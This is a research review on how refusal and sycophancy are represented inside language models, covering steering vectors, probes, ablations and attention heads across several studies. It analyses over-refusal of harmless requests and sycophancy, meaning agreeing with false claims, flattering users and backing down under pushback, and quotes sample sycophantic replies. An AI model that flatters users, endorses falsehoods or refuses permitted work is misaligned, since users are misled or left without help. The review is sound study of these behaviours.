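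The knowledge and safety directions had cosines between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they aligned best. Because each direction subtracts its own controls, a shared comparison group can't explain the similarity. Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction, scaled to length 1, lies along a common direction halfway between the two. This adds no further evidence, because the figure follows from the cosine c:

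length along the common direction = √((1 + c)/2)

For c = 0.70 this gives 0.92. Two perpendicular directions would still give 0.71.

The choice of prompts can change the result even within one model. On Gemma-2-9B, Son and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.71 between knowledge and safety refusals. On the same model, Joad and colleagues found that their direction for unsupported requests had a cosine of 0.30 with one safety direction and 0.69 with another. The 0.69 value came from two sets of requests in the same dataset, so shared wording may have raised it.

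Son and colleagues also trained probes to separate refused prompts from answered ones for one kind of refusal, then tested them on the other. Probes trained on safety refusals reached 80–86% accuracy on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58–63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal are therefore not interchangeable, despite the high cosine similarity.

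The difference between them became large only in the final layers. There, the common direction made words such as "sorry" more likely and words such as "yes", "sure" and "certainly" less likely. The remainder distinguished words about uncertainty from words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first selects refusal and then selects the reason for it. This fits the steering results of Joad and colleagues, in which the choice of direction mainly affected the reason given. The causal evidence is uneven, though, because steering raised refusal strongly in the retrained Llama model but only slightly in the retrained Gemma.

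Wording can affect comparisons with sycophancy, since a sycophancy vector built from replies that open with "Yes" or "Certainly" could point away from the common refusal direction because of those words alone.

### Refusing what is harmless

Of the behaviours in these studies, over-refusal (withholding help without good reason) is the closest to paternalism (overriding people's wishes for their own supposed good). But models often over-refuse because a request looks dangerous, not because they put the user's welfare above the user's wishes.

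Maskey and colleagues studied harmless tasks applied to harmful text, such as translating the question "How do you synthesise chlorine gas at home?" into French. They computed an over-refusal direction by subtracting the model's activations on benign prompts it answered from those on benign prompts it refused. They computed a harmful-refusal direction by subtracting the same activations from those on harmful prompts it refused. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.41 at layer 17.

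Over-refusals in that model also depended more on the task than refusals of harmful prompts did. Activations grouped by task, such as translation or sentiment classification, and over-refused prompts stayed close to answered prompts for the same task. A single direction captured 79.7% of the variation among the different tasks' directions for refusing harmful prompts, but only 46.9% for over-refusal. Maskey and colleagues conclude that refusal of harmful prompts has one direction across tasks, while over-refusal spans a larger subspace.

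That contrast is much weaker in other models. The corresponding figures were 78.9% and 74.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 73.5% and 67.3% for Gemma-3-4B. With a larger set of tasks, the cosine between the two refusal directions was 0.67 on LLaMA and 0.90 on Gemma-3. The original LLaMA analysis included only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis tasks.

Joad and colleagues found a much sharper separation on Gemma-2-9B, with a cosine of about 0.10 between over-refusal and harmful refusal. (This result doesn't come from the category they label "OverRefusal", which contrasts unsafe prompts with safe ones.) Their over-refusal direction was less stable than their harmful-refusal direction, but averaging over repeated estimates raised the cosine only to 0.12, so noise explains little of the gap between the two studies. The prompts are a more likely explanation, because many of the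 over-refused prompts that Maskey and colleagues used quote harmful text. This could make their representations similar to those of harmful requests, whether or not the model refuses.

The two kinds of refusal also respond to the same intervention. When Maskey and colleagues ablated the harmful-refusal direction in LLaMA, refusals of harmful requests fell from 65% to 20%. Over-refusals fell by more than half, from 55% to 25%, even though the over-refusal direction was only partly aligned with the ablated one. A method tailored to each task eliminated over-refusal but also reduced refusals of harmful requests to 30%, so it did not fully separate the two either.

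Zhao and colleagues found that models represent over-refused prompts as harmless. Together with the result above, this suggests that over-refusal and warranted refusal share part of the decision to refuse and differ mainly in what leads to it. Nobody has identified the shared part in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where replacing the output of any one attention head reversed at most 3 of 49 over-refusals. Researchers have, however, described a compact refusal circuit in another model, Qwen2.5-7B.

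### What this means for comparing refusal with sycophancy

A refusal direction and a sycophancy direction could have a cosine near zero and still act through the same mechanism, so a low cosine would not show that the two dispositions are separate. Researchers who test whether steering refusal affects sycophancy, or the reverse, should use strengths low enough that the model doesn't refuse or agree with everything. They should also ablate combinations of the two directions, because removing only one may leave enough of a shared signal to sustain both behaviours.

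If researchers derive the refusal direction by contrasting harmful and harmless requests, its overlap with sycophancy could reflect how the model represents harm, its decision to refuse, or a preference for negative words. A mechanism that tracks approval would most directly involve the decision to refuse, so the best contrast set would hold harmfulness fixed and compare requests that the model refuses with similar ones that it answers.

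The directions for the eleven categories all came from prompts that call for some form of non-compliance, so it is not very surprising that they all increased refusal. A sycophancy direction built without harmful requests or refusals would have no such built-in connection to refusal. If it moved refusal and over-refusal along the same trade-off, that would be much stronger evidence of a common control.

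## Do the different forms of sycophancy share a representation?

The first steering experiments used a single direction for sycophancy, as Arditi and colleagues later did for refusal. Newer experiments have found separate directions for agreement and praise, and in at least one model, agreement about facts also has a different direction from agreement about opinions. The measured relation between refusal and sycophancy could therefore depend on which form of sycophancy researchers test.

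### The single sycophancy vector

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. For sycophancy, they used multiple-choice questions about politics and language research, each with one sycophantic option and one other option. They ran the model on each question twice, once followed by the letter of the sycophantic option and once by the other letter. The vector was the average difference between the activations at the two letters.

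They then tried the vector on open questions. In one, a user suggests eating only dessert at every meal. With the vector added, Llama 2 7B produced a reply calling this a great idea and "a fun and creative way to mix things up". With the vector subtracted, it produced a warning about sugar and fat. The first reply both agrees with the idea and praises it, although the contrast set contained only answer letters and no praise.

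Steering had a modest effect on sycophancy. On 50 new multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 13B gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 63% without steering, 56% with the vector subtracted and 60% with it added, so adding the vector did not increase sycophancy on this test. For refusal, the corresponding figures were 78%, 56% and 86%. The smaller model's answers to open questions moved in the expected directions, but the average sycophancy rating GPT-4 gave them, on a ten-point scale, rose only from 0.58 to 1.26.

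*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, automated this approach. A persona vector is a difference-in-means direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy. Researchers can monitor the trait by measuring how far activations extend along the vector, or change it by steering. In their follow-up on praise, Vennemeyer and colleagues note that *Persona Vectors* used a language model to give each response a single sycophancy score. That score can rise because a response agrees more, flatters more, or both.

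Researchers were still using single sycophancy vectors in 2026. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) builds its vector from activations at the second-to-last token, *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) from activations averaged over the whole answer, and *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) from activations at the end of a multiple-choice prompt. All three compare sycophantic answers with honest or truthful ones. When the user is wrong, the sycophantic answer agrees with the user and is also false, so a vector built from this contrast can't separate agreement from falsehood.

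### Crossing agreement with correctness

Vennemeyer and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two. They varied whether the model's answer matched the user's claim and whether the answer was right, which gives four cases:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the user's claim | Genuine agreement: user says 18 − 12 = 6, model says 6 | Sycophantic agreement: user says 5, model says 5 |
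| Differs from the user's claim | Correct disagreement: user says 5, model says 6 | Incorrect disagreement: user says 6, model says 5 |

As in the subtraction example, they kept only problems that the model reliably solves when nobody suggests an answer. One of the nine datasets contained arithmetic. The others contained statements about which country a city is in, what Spanish words mean and which of two numbers is larger or smaller, as well as common factual claims and counterfactual claims. Two of them repeated the city and Spanish statements with "not" added. A direction that works across all nine is unlikely to depend on the vocabulary of arithmetic.

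For praise, they inserted a compliment to the user into half of the responses. They varied the adjectives and sentence structure because, if every compliment had contained the word "brilliant", the praise direction might have encoded only that word. They also included remarks that resemble compliments but aren't, such as "You are not exceptional" and "perfectly adequate", and they counted "terribly effective" as praise despite the word "terribly".

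The unsteered model almost never endorsed a false claim on these problems, so most of the sycophantic answers in the contrast set were ones it would not have generated itself. The resulting directions show how the model represents agreeing or flattering text that it is given, which may differ from what causes it to generate such text.

### Where the directions separate

For each form, Vennemeyer and colleagues subtracted the average activation of all other examples from the average activation of the examples showing that form. They did this in every layer for every dataset, then took the main direction the nine datasets shared.

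In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, but the directions partly realigned from layer 30 onward. The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions in every layer.

The classification results showed the same pattern. In the early layers of LLaMA-3.3-70B, the directions identified disagreement almost perfectly but labelled 42% of sycophantic agreements as genuine. In the late layers, that error fell to 7%. The early layers therefore seem to represent whether the response agrees with the user, and later layers whether that agreement is warranted. Praise was already easy to detect by layer 8 in Qwen3-30B.

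We can judge these cosines by comparing them with the cosine between two estimates of the same direction. In LLaMA-3.3-70B, directions from arithmetic and from common factual claims had a cosine of 0.68 when both came from the final token of the response. The values of 0.07 and 0.2 are clearly low by comparison, although the comparison is across two models. Two tokens earlier, the cosine between the arithmetic and factual directions was −0.12. Vectors built from different token positions may therefore have little in common, even when researchers call them all "sycophancy".

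The same pattern appeared in GPT-OSS-20B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.3-70B and Qwen3-4B. By contrast, *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which compares modes of sycophancy such as ingratiation and conflict avoidance, found that the modes were almost parallel along a shared axis. Part of that alignment could come from comparing every mode with the same neutral responses, as happened with the refusal categories that Joad and colleagues studied.

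### Steering each form

Directions can differ even if the model uses them for the same purpose, so Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered three models with each direction. They measured how much the steered form changed and how much the more affected of the other two changed. The figures below are in percentage points, averaged over all layers.

| Model | Steered form | Change in that form | Largest change in another form |
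|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

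In both Qwen models, steering along each direction changed its own form of sycophancy far more than the others. The result for LLaMA is less clear. Steering along the praise direction changed one kind of agreement by 7.89 points on average, more than steering along either agreement direction changed its own form. The praise direction had a very strong effect in that model, so weaker steering might have been more selective.

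The praise measurement was also artificial. The researchers made the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier judged whether the adjective was flattering. An agreement vector could make the model compliment users spontaneously more often without changing which adjective it picks when it has to describe them.

They then removed directions instead of adding them. For each form, they combined the directions from all nine datasets into a subspace and removed that subspace from the activations. Removing the praise subspace left both kinds of agreement detectable, and removing the subspace for either kind of agreement left praise detectable. In early layers, removing one kind of agreement made the other harder to detect, which is consistent with the general agreement signal in those layers.

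Each form also became undetectable when they removed its own subspace, but this is nearly guaranteed because every example then scores zero along the deleted direction. The informative result is that the other forms remained detectable. In a stronger check that combined the two methods, they removed the subspaces of the other two forms before steering with one direction, and the steering remained selective.

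### Two features that could look like two kinds of agreement

These results show that sycophantic and genuine agreement have different directions, but not that the model has a feature dedicated to sycophantic agreement. The following example, which is the author's own, produces the same pattern from two ordinary features: whether the response agrees with the user and whether its answer is correct.

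Give each response two coordinates. The first is 1 if it agrees and −1 if it disagrees. The second is 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Genuine agreement is then (1, 1), sycophantic agreement is (1, −1), and the two kinds of disagreement are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If all four cases are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three gives

- sycophantic agreement direction: (1, −1) − (−1/3, 1/3) = (4/3, −4/3)
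- genuine agreement direction: (1, 1) − (−1/3, −1/3) = (4/3, 4/3)

The cosine between them is zero. If the correctness signal has strength k relative to the agreement signal, the cosine becomes

cos = (1 − k²) / (1 + k²)

With k = 0.07 this is 0.99, and with k = 0.93 it is 0.07. The drop that Vennemeyer and colleagues measured between the early layers and layer 25 could therefore mean that information about correctness grows until it is nearly as strong as information about agreement, while the two kinds of agreement share one agreement feature throughout.

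This hypothetical model would also respond selectively to steering. Adding the sycophantic agreement direction pushes it towards agreeing and towards wrong answers. Both pushes favour 5 when the user wrongly says 5. When the user correctly says 6, the push towards wrong answers roughly cancels the push towards agreeing, so genuine agreement barely changes.

Researchers could tell the explanations apart by computing an agreement direction twice, once using only cases where the user is right and once using only cases where the user is wrong. If the two directions aligned, the model would probably have a single agreement feature. It would then be natural to look for a link between that feature and approval, since users may enjoy agreement whether or not they are right.

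The example also limits how much agreement and praise could have in common. Suppose the agreement and correctness features are perpendicular and equally strong. If praise has a cosine of at most 0.2 with both kinds of agreement, its cosine with the underlying agreement feature is at most (0.2 + 0.2)/√2, or about 0.28. A large overlap is therefore unlikely in that case, but a modest one is possible. In the earlier approval example, a shared approval component half as strong as the rest of each direction produced a cosine of only 0.2.

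### Outside the controlled datasets

The separation held on harder questions, but the effects were much smaller. One test used 2,451 items in which users suggest answers to questions that attract misconceptions. For example, a user asks what lies beneath Denver Airport and says they think it is a secret military base. Without steering, Qwen3-30B endorsed the misinformation in 49.8% of all responses. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered one late layer with a coefficient of 32, compared with 4 in the main experiment. Subtracting the sycophantic agreement direction lowered the rate by 4.5 percentage points, and adding it raised the rate by 2.9 points. Genuine agreement changed by at most 0.2 points.

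The researchers did not check whether the model could answer these questions correctly, so some of the endorsements may have been errors rather than sycophancy. The praise direction had almost no effect on agreement, but the dataset contains no praise, so the test could only detect the direction's side effects, not its effect on praise.

A second test used SYCON-Bench, in which a user keeps pressing a false assumption over several turns. Steering with the sycophantic agreement direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine agreement direction. It also made the model change its position 0.14 more times per conversation, compared with 0.10 for the genuine agreement direction, so only the first measure clearly separates the two directions. The researchers also built these directions from responses to SYCON-Bench, so the test doesn't show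 that a direction learned from arithmetic carries over to real arguments.

Researchers have not tested praise in a comparable way. The directions came from compliments that the researchers inserted, and most of the evidence about natural praise comes from text, not activations. The follow-up study by Vennemeyer and colleagues suggests that inserted compliments may be unrepresentative of natural praise. It distinguishes praise of the person, such as "You must be so smart", from praise of their effort or their work. In all four models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, most excessive praise was of the person's work, such as calling a shallow argument strong and nuanced.

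Praising someone's argument is closer to agreeing with it than calling the person brilliant, so a direction built from natural praise might overlap more with agreement than the direction built from inserted compliments did. The subject matter could also affect the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning but only 0.3% of responses to chemistry questions. Agreement is easy to check on arithmetic and simple facts, but models seldom flatter people in those settings.

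All the interventions were also linear and acted on the residual stream. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the model could contain shared nonlinear structure. They conclude only that the forms are not a single direction, and a linear test is enough to support that.

### Why one vector can still change several forms

Vennemeyer and colleagues use a result by Nora Belrose on difference-in-means to explain how earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as a whole even if agreement and praise are separate. When the labels in a contrast set combine several concepts, the resulting vector still overlaps with the direction of each one.

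Suppose a is a direction for agreement and p is a perpendicular direction for praise, both of length 1. Every sycophantic example in a contrast set agrees with the user, and 40% of them also contain praise that the honest examples lack. The difference-in-means is

v = a + 0.4p

Adding v moves the model by 1 along the agreement direction and by 0.4 along the praise direction. Adding 2.5v moves it by 1 along the praise direction, which may well be enough to produce compliments. A judge who gives a single sycophancy score would then report a stronger effect, without showing that two separate directions had contributed to it.

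If a coarse sycophancy vector changes the refusal rate, the effect could come from its agreement component, its praise component or something else in the contrast set. The vector may also change how often the model agrees with true claims, so a lower sycophancy score doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

### Facts and opinions

A model may represent agreement along more than one direction. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared factual sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer, with opinion sycophancy, where it abandons a neutral position and adopts the user's view. In the two-turn conversations they built, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, and the assistant corrects the claim or disagrees. The user then objects with one of ten stock phrases, such as "That's not correct."

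GPT-5-mini wrote the conversation up to that point, and the model under study wrote the next reply. The sycophantic replies were therefore the model's own, unlike most of those in the experiment on agreement and praise. GPT-5 labelled the replies, and a human annotator agreed with its labels on 88% of a sample of 100.

The researchers trained a probe to distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies of one kind, then tested it on the other. They did the same with steering vectors. The two models gave very different results:

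| Test | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual probe, tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe, tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Factual sycophancy, steered with factual vector | 68 points | 22 points |
| Factual sycophancy, steered with opinion vector | 64 points | 11 points |
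| Opinion sycophancy, steered with opinion vector | 80 points | 59 points |
| Opinion sycophancy, steered with factual vector | 82 points | 19 points |
| Cosine between the two vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

The probe scores are AUROCs, and the steering figures are the largest changes in the sycophancy rate. In Gemma, each vector worked about equally well on both kinds of sycophancy. In Llama, each vector worked better on the kind it was made from, and the two vectors were nearly perpendicular.

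The two behaviours can share a direction and still occur at different rates. Before the researchers balanced the examples, Gemma gave in on 74.0% of the factual conversations and 25.9% of the opinion conversations, excluding replies that fitted neither label. Some other part of the model must affect how readily Gemma gives in to each kind of disagreement.

Shared wording could explain some of Gemma's alignment. When Baez and colleagues trained a classifier on only the words in the replies, it scored 0.97 for factual sycophancy and 0.91 for opinion sycophancy, almost as high as the probes. Gemma's sycophantic replies often resemble each other. In an example about the Nile, it told the user "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and apologised, and in one about museums, it told the user that they were right to push back. A vector that encouraged this kind of opening could raise the rates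 of both factual and opinion sycophancy even if the model processed facts and opinions separately.

For Llama, the word classifier scored 0.88 and 0.84, so the activations carried somewhat more information than the words. Controlling the two kinds of sycophancy separately also worked better for Llama. With unusable or ambiguous replies kept below a fixed limit, one combined vector reduced factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14%, while applying the two vectors with separately chosen strengths reduced them to 9% and 7%. The gain for opinions is substantial, but some improvement is expected because two adjustable strengths allow more settings than one.

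Refusals often contain apologies, and Son and colleagues found that a common refusal direction makes "sorry" more likely. A sycophancy direction built from models backing down could align with it because those models also apologise, as in the Nile example. This is less likely for a direction built from one-turn agreement, where the model has nothing to apologise for.

### Stated opinions and bare doubt

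A user can also pressure a model without saying what answer they want. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this kind of pressure acts through the same attention heads as a stated opinion. The study used science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong once the user named an incorrect option.

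They ran each question with and without the opinion, then copied activations at the final token of the prompt from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If Δ is how much the model favours the right answer over the one that the user named, then

recovery = (Δ after copying − Δ with opinion) / (Δ without opinion − Δ with opinion)

Suppose Δ is 4 without the opinion and −2 with it. If copying one activation raises Δ from −2 to 1, recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. A recovery of 1 means copying the activation completely undid the effect of the opinion.

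A change of answer can also involve mechanisms that the model uses for every question. To identify these, the researchers made another version in which the user expressed no opinion and they swapped the letters of two options, so that the correct answer had a different letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying activations affected this version only from layer 17 onward, but affected the version with a stated opinion from around layer 12. The user's opinion therefore reached the end of the prompt before the model had selected an answer.

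A few early attention heads carried most of the opinion's influence. Copying the outputs of four of them reduced sycophancy on the selected questions from 100% to 13.5%. The signal was spread across more heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, where copying the outputs of ten heads reduced sycophancy to 18.6% and 23.0%. Switching these heads off also reduced sycophancy but mostly preserved accuracy on questions without an opinion, so they weren't simply heads the model needs to answer any question.

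Chen and colleagues then changed how the user expressed the opinion. In one version, the question had no lettered options. In another, the user gave the opinion only after the model had answered. In a third, the user described the answer without naming it, for instance by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". In each version, eight of Llama's ten strongest heads were the same as before. These heads therefore seem to indicate which answer the user prefers, and they don't depend on a particular phrase or letter.

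The results differed when the user expressed doubt without naming another answer, saying only that they didn't think the answer was right and asking "Are you sure?" Four of the ten strongest early heads were the same as for a stated opinion. Across all the early heads, the correlation between effects in these two cases was 0.27, compared with 0.73 to 0.86 for the other variations. Some heads that contributed to the change of answer under doubt alone had the opposite effect when the user named an answer.

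Several of these heads carried information about the model's original, correct answer. The researchers infer that the heads suppress that answer and the model then picks another. This fits the task because a user who only expresses doubt gives the model no other answer to copy. But the probes don't show how later layers use the information, so the evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence that the two situations involve different heads. In Mistral, too, the heads involved were largely different when the user only expressed doubt. Gemma changed its answer too rarely to test, leaving only 12 usable examples.

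The conversations in Baez and colleagues' study fall between these cases. The user states a claim or opinion at the start, then objects in the final message without naming an answer. A model could respond by returning to the user's earlier statement, abandoning its own answer, or both. Two vectors built from "pushback" may therefore come from different mechanisms if users had already stated their beliefs in only one of the studies.

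Neither set of heads is evidence that the model estimates approval. An early head that indicates which answer the user prefers could inform an estimate of the user's reaction, a tendency to defer, or the in-context updating that Shapira and colleagues propose. Switching off the head would reduce sycophancy in all three cases.

### Which sycophancy to compare with refusal

A study that reports a cosine between refusal and "the sycophancy direction" should specify the form of sycophancy and the comparison used. Sycophantic agreement could refer to endorsing a false sum, adopting a political opinion or backing down when someone asks "Are you sure?". In Llama-3.1-8B, the first two may have nearly perpendicular directions, and the third may depend on different attention heads. One form could therefore align with refusal while the others do not.

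Unrequested praise is particularly useful for distinguishing approval from general compliance, because general compliance explains it less well. If the refusal direction opposed both unrequested praise and agreement, approval would become more plausible as an explanation, whereas if it opposed only agreement, general compliance would be the simpler explanation.

The praise would have to be unrequested. In the follow-up study by Vennemeyer and colleagues, adding "What do you think?" to a user's message raised the rate of excessive praise from 7.1% to 15.2% in GPT-5.4 and from 20.4% to 37.7% in Qwen3-30B. They suggest that the question may make models assume the user wants validation, but it also asks for an evaluation, so general compliance could contribute to the increase.

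An approval-tracking mechanism that explained both refusal and sycophancy would first have to link agreement with praise. There is little evidence for that link, since the directions for agreement and praise overlap only slightly and can be steered almost independently in the Qwen models. But selective steering doesn't rule out a common cause earlier in the computation. For example, a model might form an estimate of the user's approval in one layer, which then influences separate directions for praise and agreement several layers later. Steering the praise direction would produce compliments without changing the estimate, so agreement would stay the same.

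Researchers could look for such an estimate with the test described earlier, which changes only the user's stated preferences and not the claim. The difference in activations before the model replies would give a candidate approval direction. If adding this direction increased both praise and agreement, and ablating it reduced both, researchers would have a shared mechanism to compare with refusal.

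## Do sycophancy steering vectors isolate sycophancy?

A vector that makes a model endorse fewer false claims may have made it contrary rather than less sycophantic, so that it rejects true claims as well. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) calls this forced contrarianism and describes a model that, when steered strongly away from sycophancy, responded to a basic arithmetic fact with "No, I don't have the ability to disagree or disagree with a mathematical statement."

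That reply also looks like a refusal, and a scorer that searches for stock phrases might count it as one. Researchers could then conclude that sycophancy and refusal share a mechanism when the vector had only made the model say "no" more often. Cosine similarities can mislead in the same way, because the common refusal direction that Son and colleagues found also makes "yes" less likely.

A vector could also make the model stubborn, so that it keeps its first answer whatever the user says. These effects look identical if researchers test only false claims:

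| Effect of the vector | User states a falsehood | User states a truth the model knows | User rightly objects to a wrong answer | User makes a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sycophantic | Disagrees | Agrees | Changes its answer | Helps |
| Contrary | Disagrees | Disagrees | Rejects the objection | May refuse |
| Stubborn | Disagrees | Agrees | Keeps its answer | Helps |

### Testing both sides of a topic

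For *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) wrote two opposing statements for each of 25 topics. For example, the user thinks the Earth is flat in one prompt and round in another. Other pairs are about taste, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Buchan prompted Llama-3-8B to talk like a friend and say whether it agreed.

Buchan called a topic sycophantic only if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. Seven topics qualified, including cats and dogs. Books and movies did not, because the model agreed 90% of the time that books are better but only 16% of the time that movies are better. Testing only the first claim would have made the model look sycophantic on this topic.

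The steering vector was the average activation before disagreement minus the average before agreement, at the last prompt token in layer 8. Adding it cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, from a baseline of 93%. Agreement with well-established facts fell by 14%, from a baseline of 96%. The 14% figure seems to leave out a statement about dinosaurs that the model agreed with only 55% of the time before steering. Across all six facts, the drop was 20%.

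The vector therefore doesn't isolate sycophancy. Buchan also rejects the idea that it pushes equally towards disagreement on every statement, because the two drops differ so much. But an equal push can produce unequal drops if the model agrees more firmly with some statements than others, and agreement rates near 100% are a poor measure of firmness. Let p be the probability of agreeing, and suppose steering lowers the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 5 for every statement. An opinion that starts at 2.6 (93% agreement) falls to −2.4 (8%), while a fact that starts at 7 (99.9%) falls only to 2 (88%). Buchan ran 20 trials per statement, too few to distinguish 99.9% from 96% reliably, so a uniform push remains possible.

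Agreement also depended on the prompt. Removing the instruction to talk like a friend lowered agreement on three of the sycophantic topics from 93% to 5% with no steering. At half the main strength, the vector lowered agreement with three facts from 100% to 70% under this neutral prompt, but only to 97% under the friendly one. Researchers who test a vector only on the kind of prompt it came from could therefore underestimate how much it makes the model disagree with facts.

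*Sycophancy Steering* (2026), a small project on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, found a larger side effect. Its author made a steering vector by subtracting the model's activations when it was forced to begin with "Yes" from its activations when it was forced to begin with "Actually". At a strength of 3, the vector raised the model's rejection of misconceptions from 68% to 90%, but correct responses to 20 true statements fell from 95% to 85%. At a strength of 5, the model rejected every misconception but responded correctly to only 45% of the true statements. The author calls this a contrarian or refusal direction, but "refusal" here means declining to agree. The experiment included no harmful requests, so it isn't evidence about refusal in the usual sense.

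### What can be read and what can be changed

Buchan distinguishes between what researchers can read from a model's activations and what they can change through them. He found the ten dimensions along which activations varied most for agreement on sycophantic topics, and did the same for agreement with facts. The two sets had an overlap of 0.15, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, compared with an average of 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. But the steering vector lay about equally within both sets (31% and 33% of its squared length). Buchan concludes that the model distinguishes the two kinds of agreement, but that this vector can't target one of them.

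The evidence that the model distinguishes sycophantic from factual agreement is weaker than it looks. The activations come from before the answer begins, so repeated trials of one prompt should give nearly the same activation. The comparison therefore rests on 14 sycophantic prompts, mostly about things like pets, seasons and drinks, and six factual ones about science and history. The model could represent those subjects in different dimensions even if it had a single representation of agreement. Random splits mix the subjects together, so they don't control for this.

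The steering vector comes mostly from comparing prompts the model tends to reject, many of them false, with prompts it tends to accept, many of them true. Adding the vector may therefore partly make a true statement look like a false one to the model.

Buchan offers two explanations for why a distinction might be readable but hard to steer. A few attention heads may carry it, and their signal may be diluted once it joins the residual stream. Alternatively, the two kinds of agreement may diverge only as the model writes its answer. If the first explanation is right, steering individual heads should work better.

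### Steering attention heads

It did work better in Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. Two models answered questions from TruthfulQA, the user said "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the models answered again. In Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the residual stream separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic examples with 99.6% accuracy. The researchers then steered with the probes' directions and measured how many initially correct answers became wrong:

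| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction in MLP output | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe directions in selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random directions in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |

In Llama, steering the residual stream did no better than adding random directions to the heads. The comparison somewhat favours heads, because the researchers could tune how many heads to steer as well as how strongly. The benefit also varied on other questions, with Gemma's rate falling from 52.0% to 44.4% on the MMLU benchmark but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC.

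Genadi and colleagues did not report a check for stubbornness, but their published accuracies and the rates above allow one. They imply that Gemma corrected about 24% of its initially wrong answers after the objection without steering, and 39% with the heads steered. For Llama, the figures are 25% and 22%. Steering the heads therefore seems to have made neither model much more stubborn. It could still have made them disagree with users who are right, since no user made a true claim.

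Other ways of reducing sycophancy do seem to cause stubbornness. Shapira and colleagues tried prompts that warn against sycophancy and, in two open-weight models, activation steering. They measured how often models adopted a position when it came from the user and when it came from a source described as reliable. For half the questions, the model had answered incorrectly and the position offered was the correct answer. The interventions lowered both rates together, with a correlation of 0.87 in frontier models and 0.90 in open-weight ones.

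The researchers then set 1,000 weights to zero in each open-weight model, choosing them only for their effect on sycophantic answers. Sycophancy fell and general abilities stayed largely intact, but the models also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. Steering vectors reduced sycophancy less consistently than this pruning when the questions or the form of pressure changed.

### A direction that disappeared on new questions

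The 99.6% probe accuracy may partly reflect wording. In the example pair that Genadi and colleagues give, the two conversations are identical until the model's second reply, so a probe could tell them apart only from that reply. It opens with "You are absolutely correct to question me!" in one conversation and "I understand your doubt" in the other.

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B answer trivia questions. The user then pushed back in one of four ways, such as by expressing doubt or saying that the answer was upsetting. The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in about 42% and 43% of cases. The researchers read activations before the second reply began and compared cases where the model switched with cases where it held firm on the same question, so that the topic couldn't explain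 the difference.

In a pilot on Qwen with 26 examples of each kind, the researchers scored each question with a direction built from the others and got an AUROC of 0.53, close to guessing. An earlier AUROC of 0.81 came from scoring the direction on the same examples they had built it from.

A rough calculation, which is the author's own, shows how noise could produce this. Suppose the activations are pure noise, spread evenly over d dimensions, with m examples in each group. Each example contributes to its own group's average, so it scores slightly higher along the resulting direction than it should. The AUROC on those same examples is then about

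Φ(√(d/m))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m = 26, noise in only 17 dimensions gives 0.79, the value that Aamir and Bin Adil report at their chosen layer. The full Qwen sample had 143 switches and 212 cases of holding firm, equivalent to about 171 per group, and the same formula gives 0.62. That is also what they found. The match could be partly luck, because examples that share a question aren't independent, but it needs no real direction at all.

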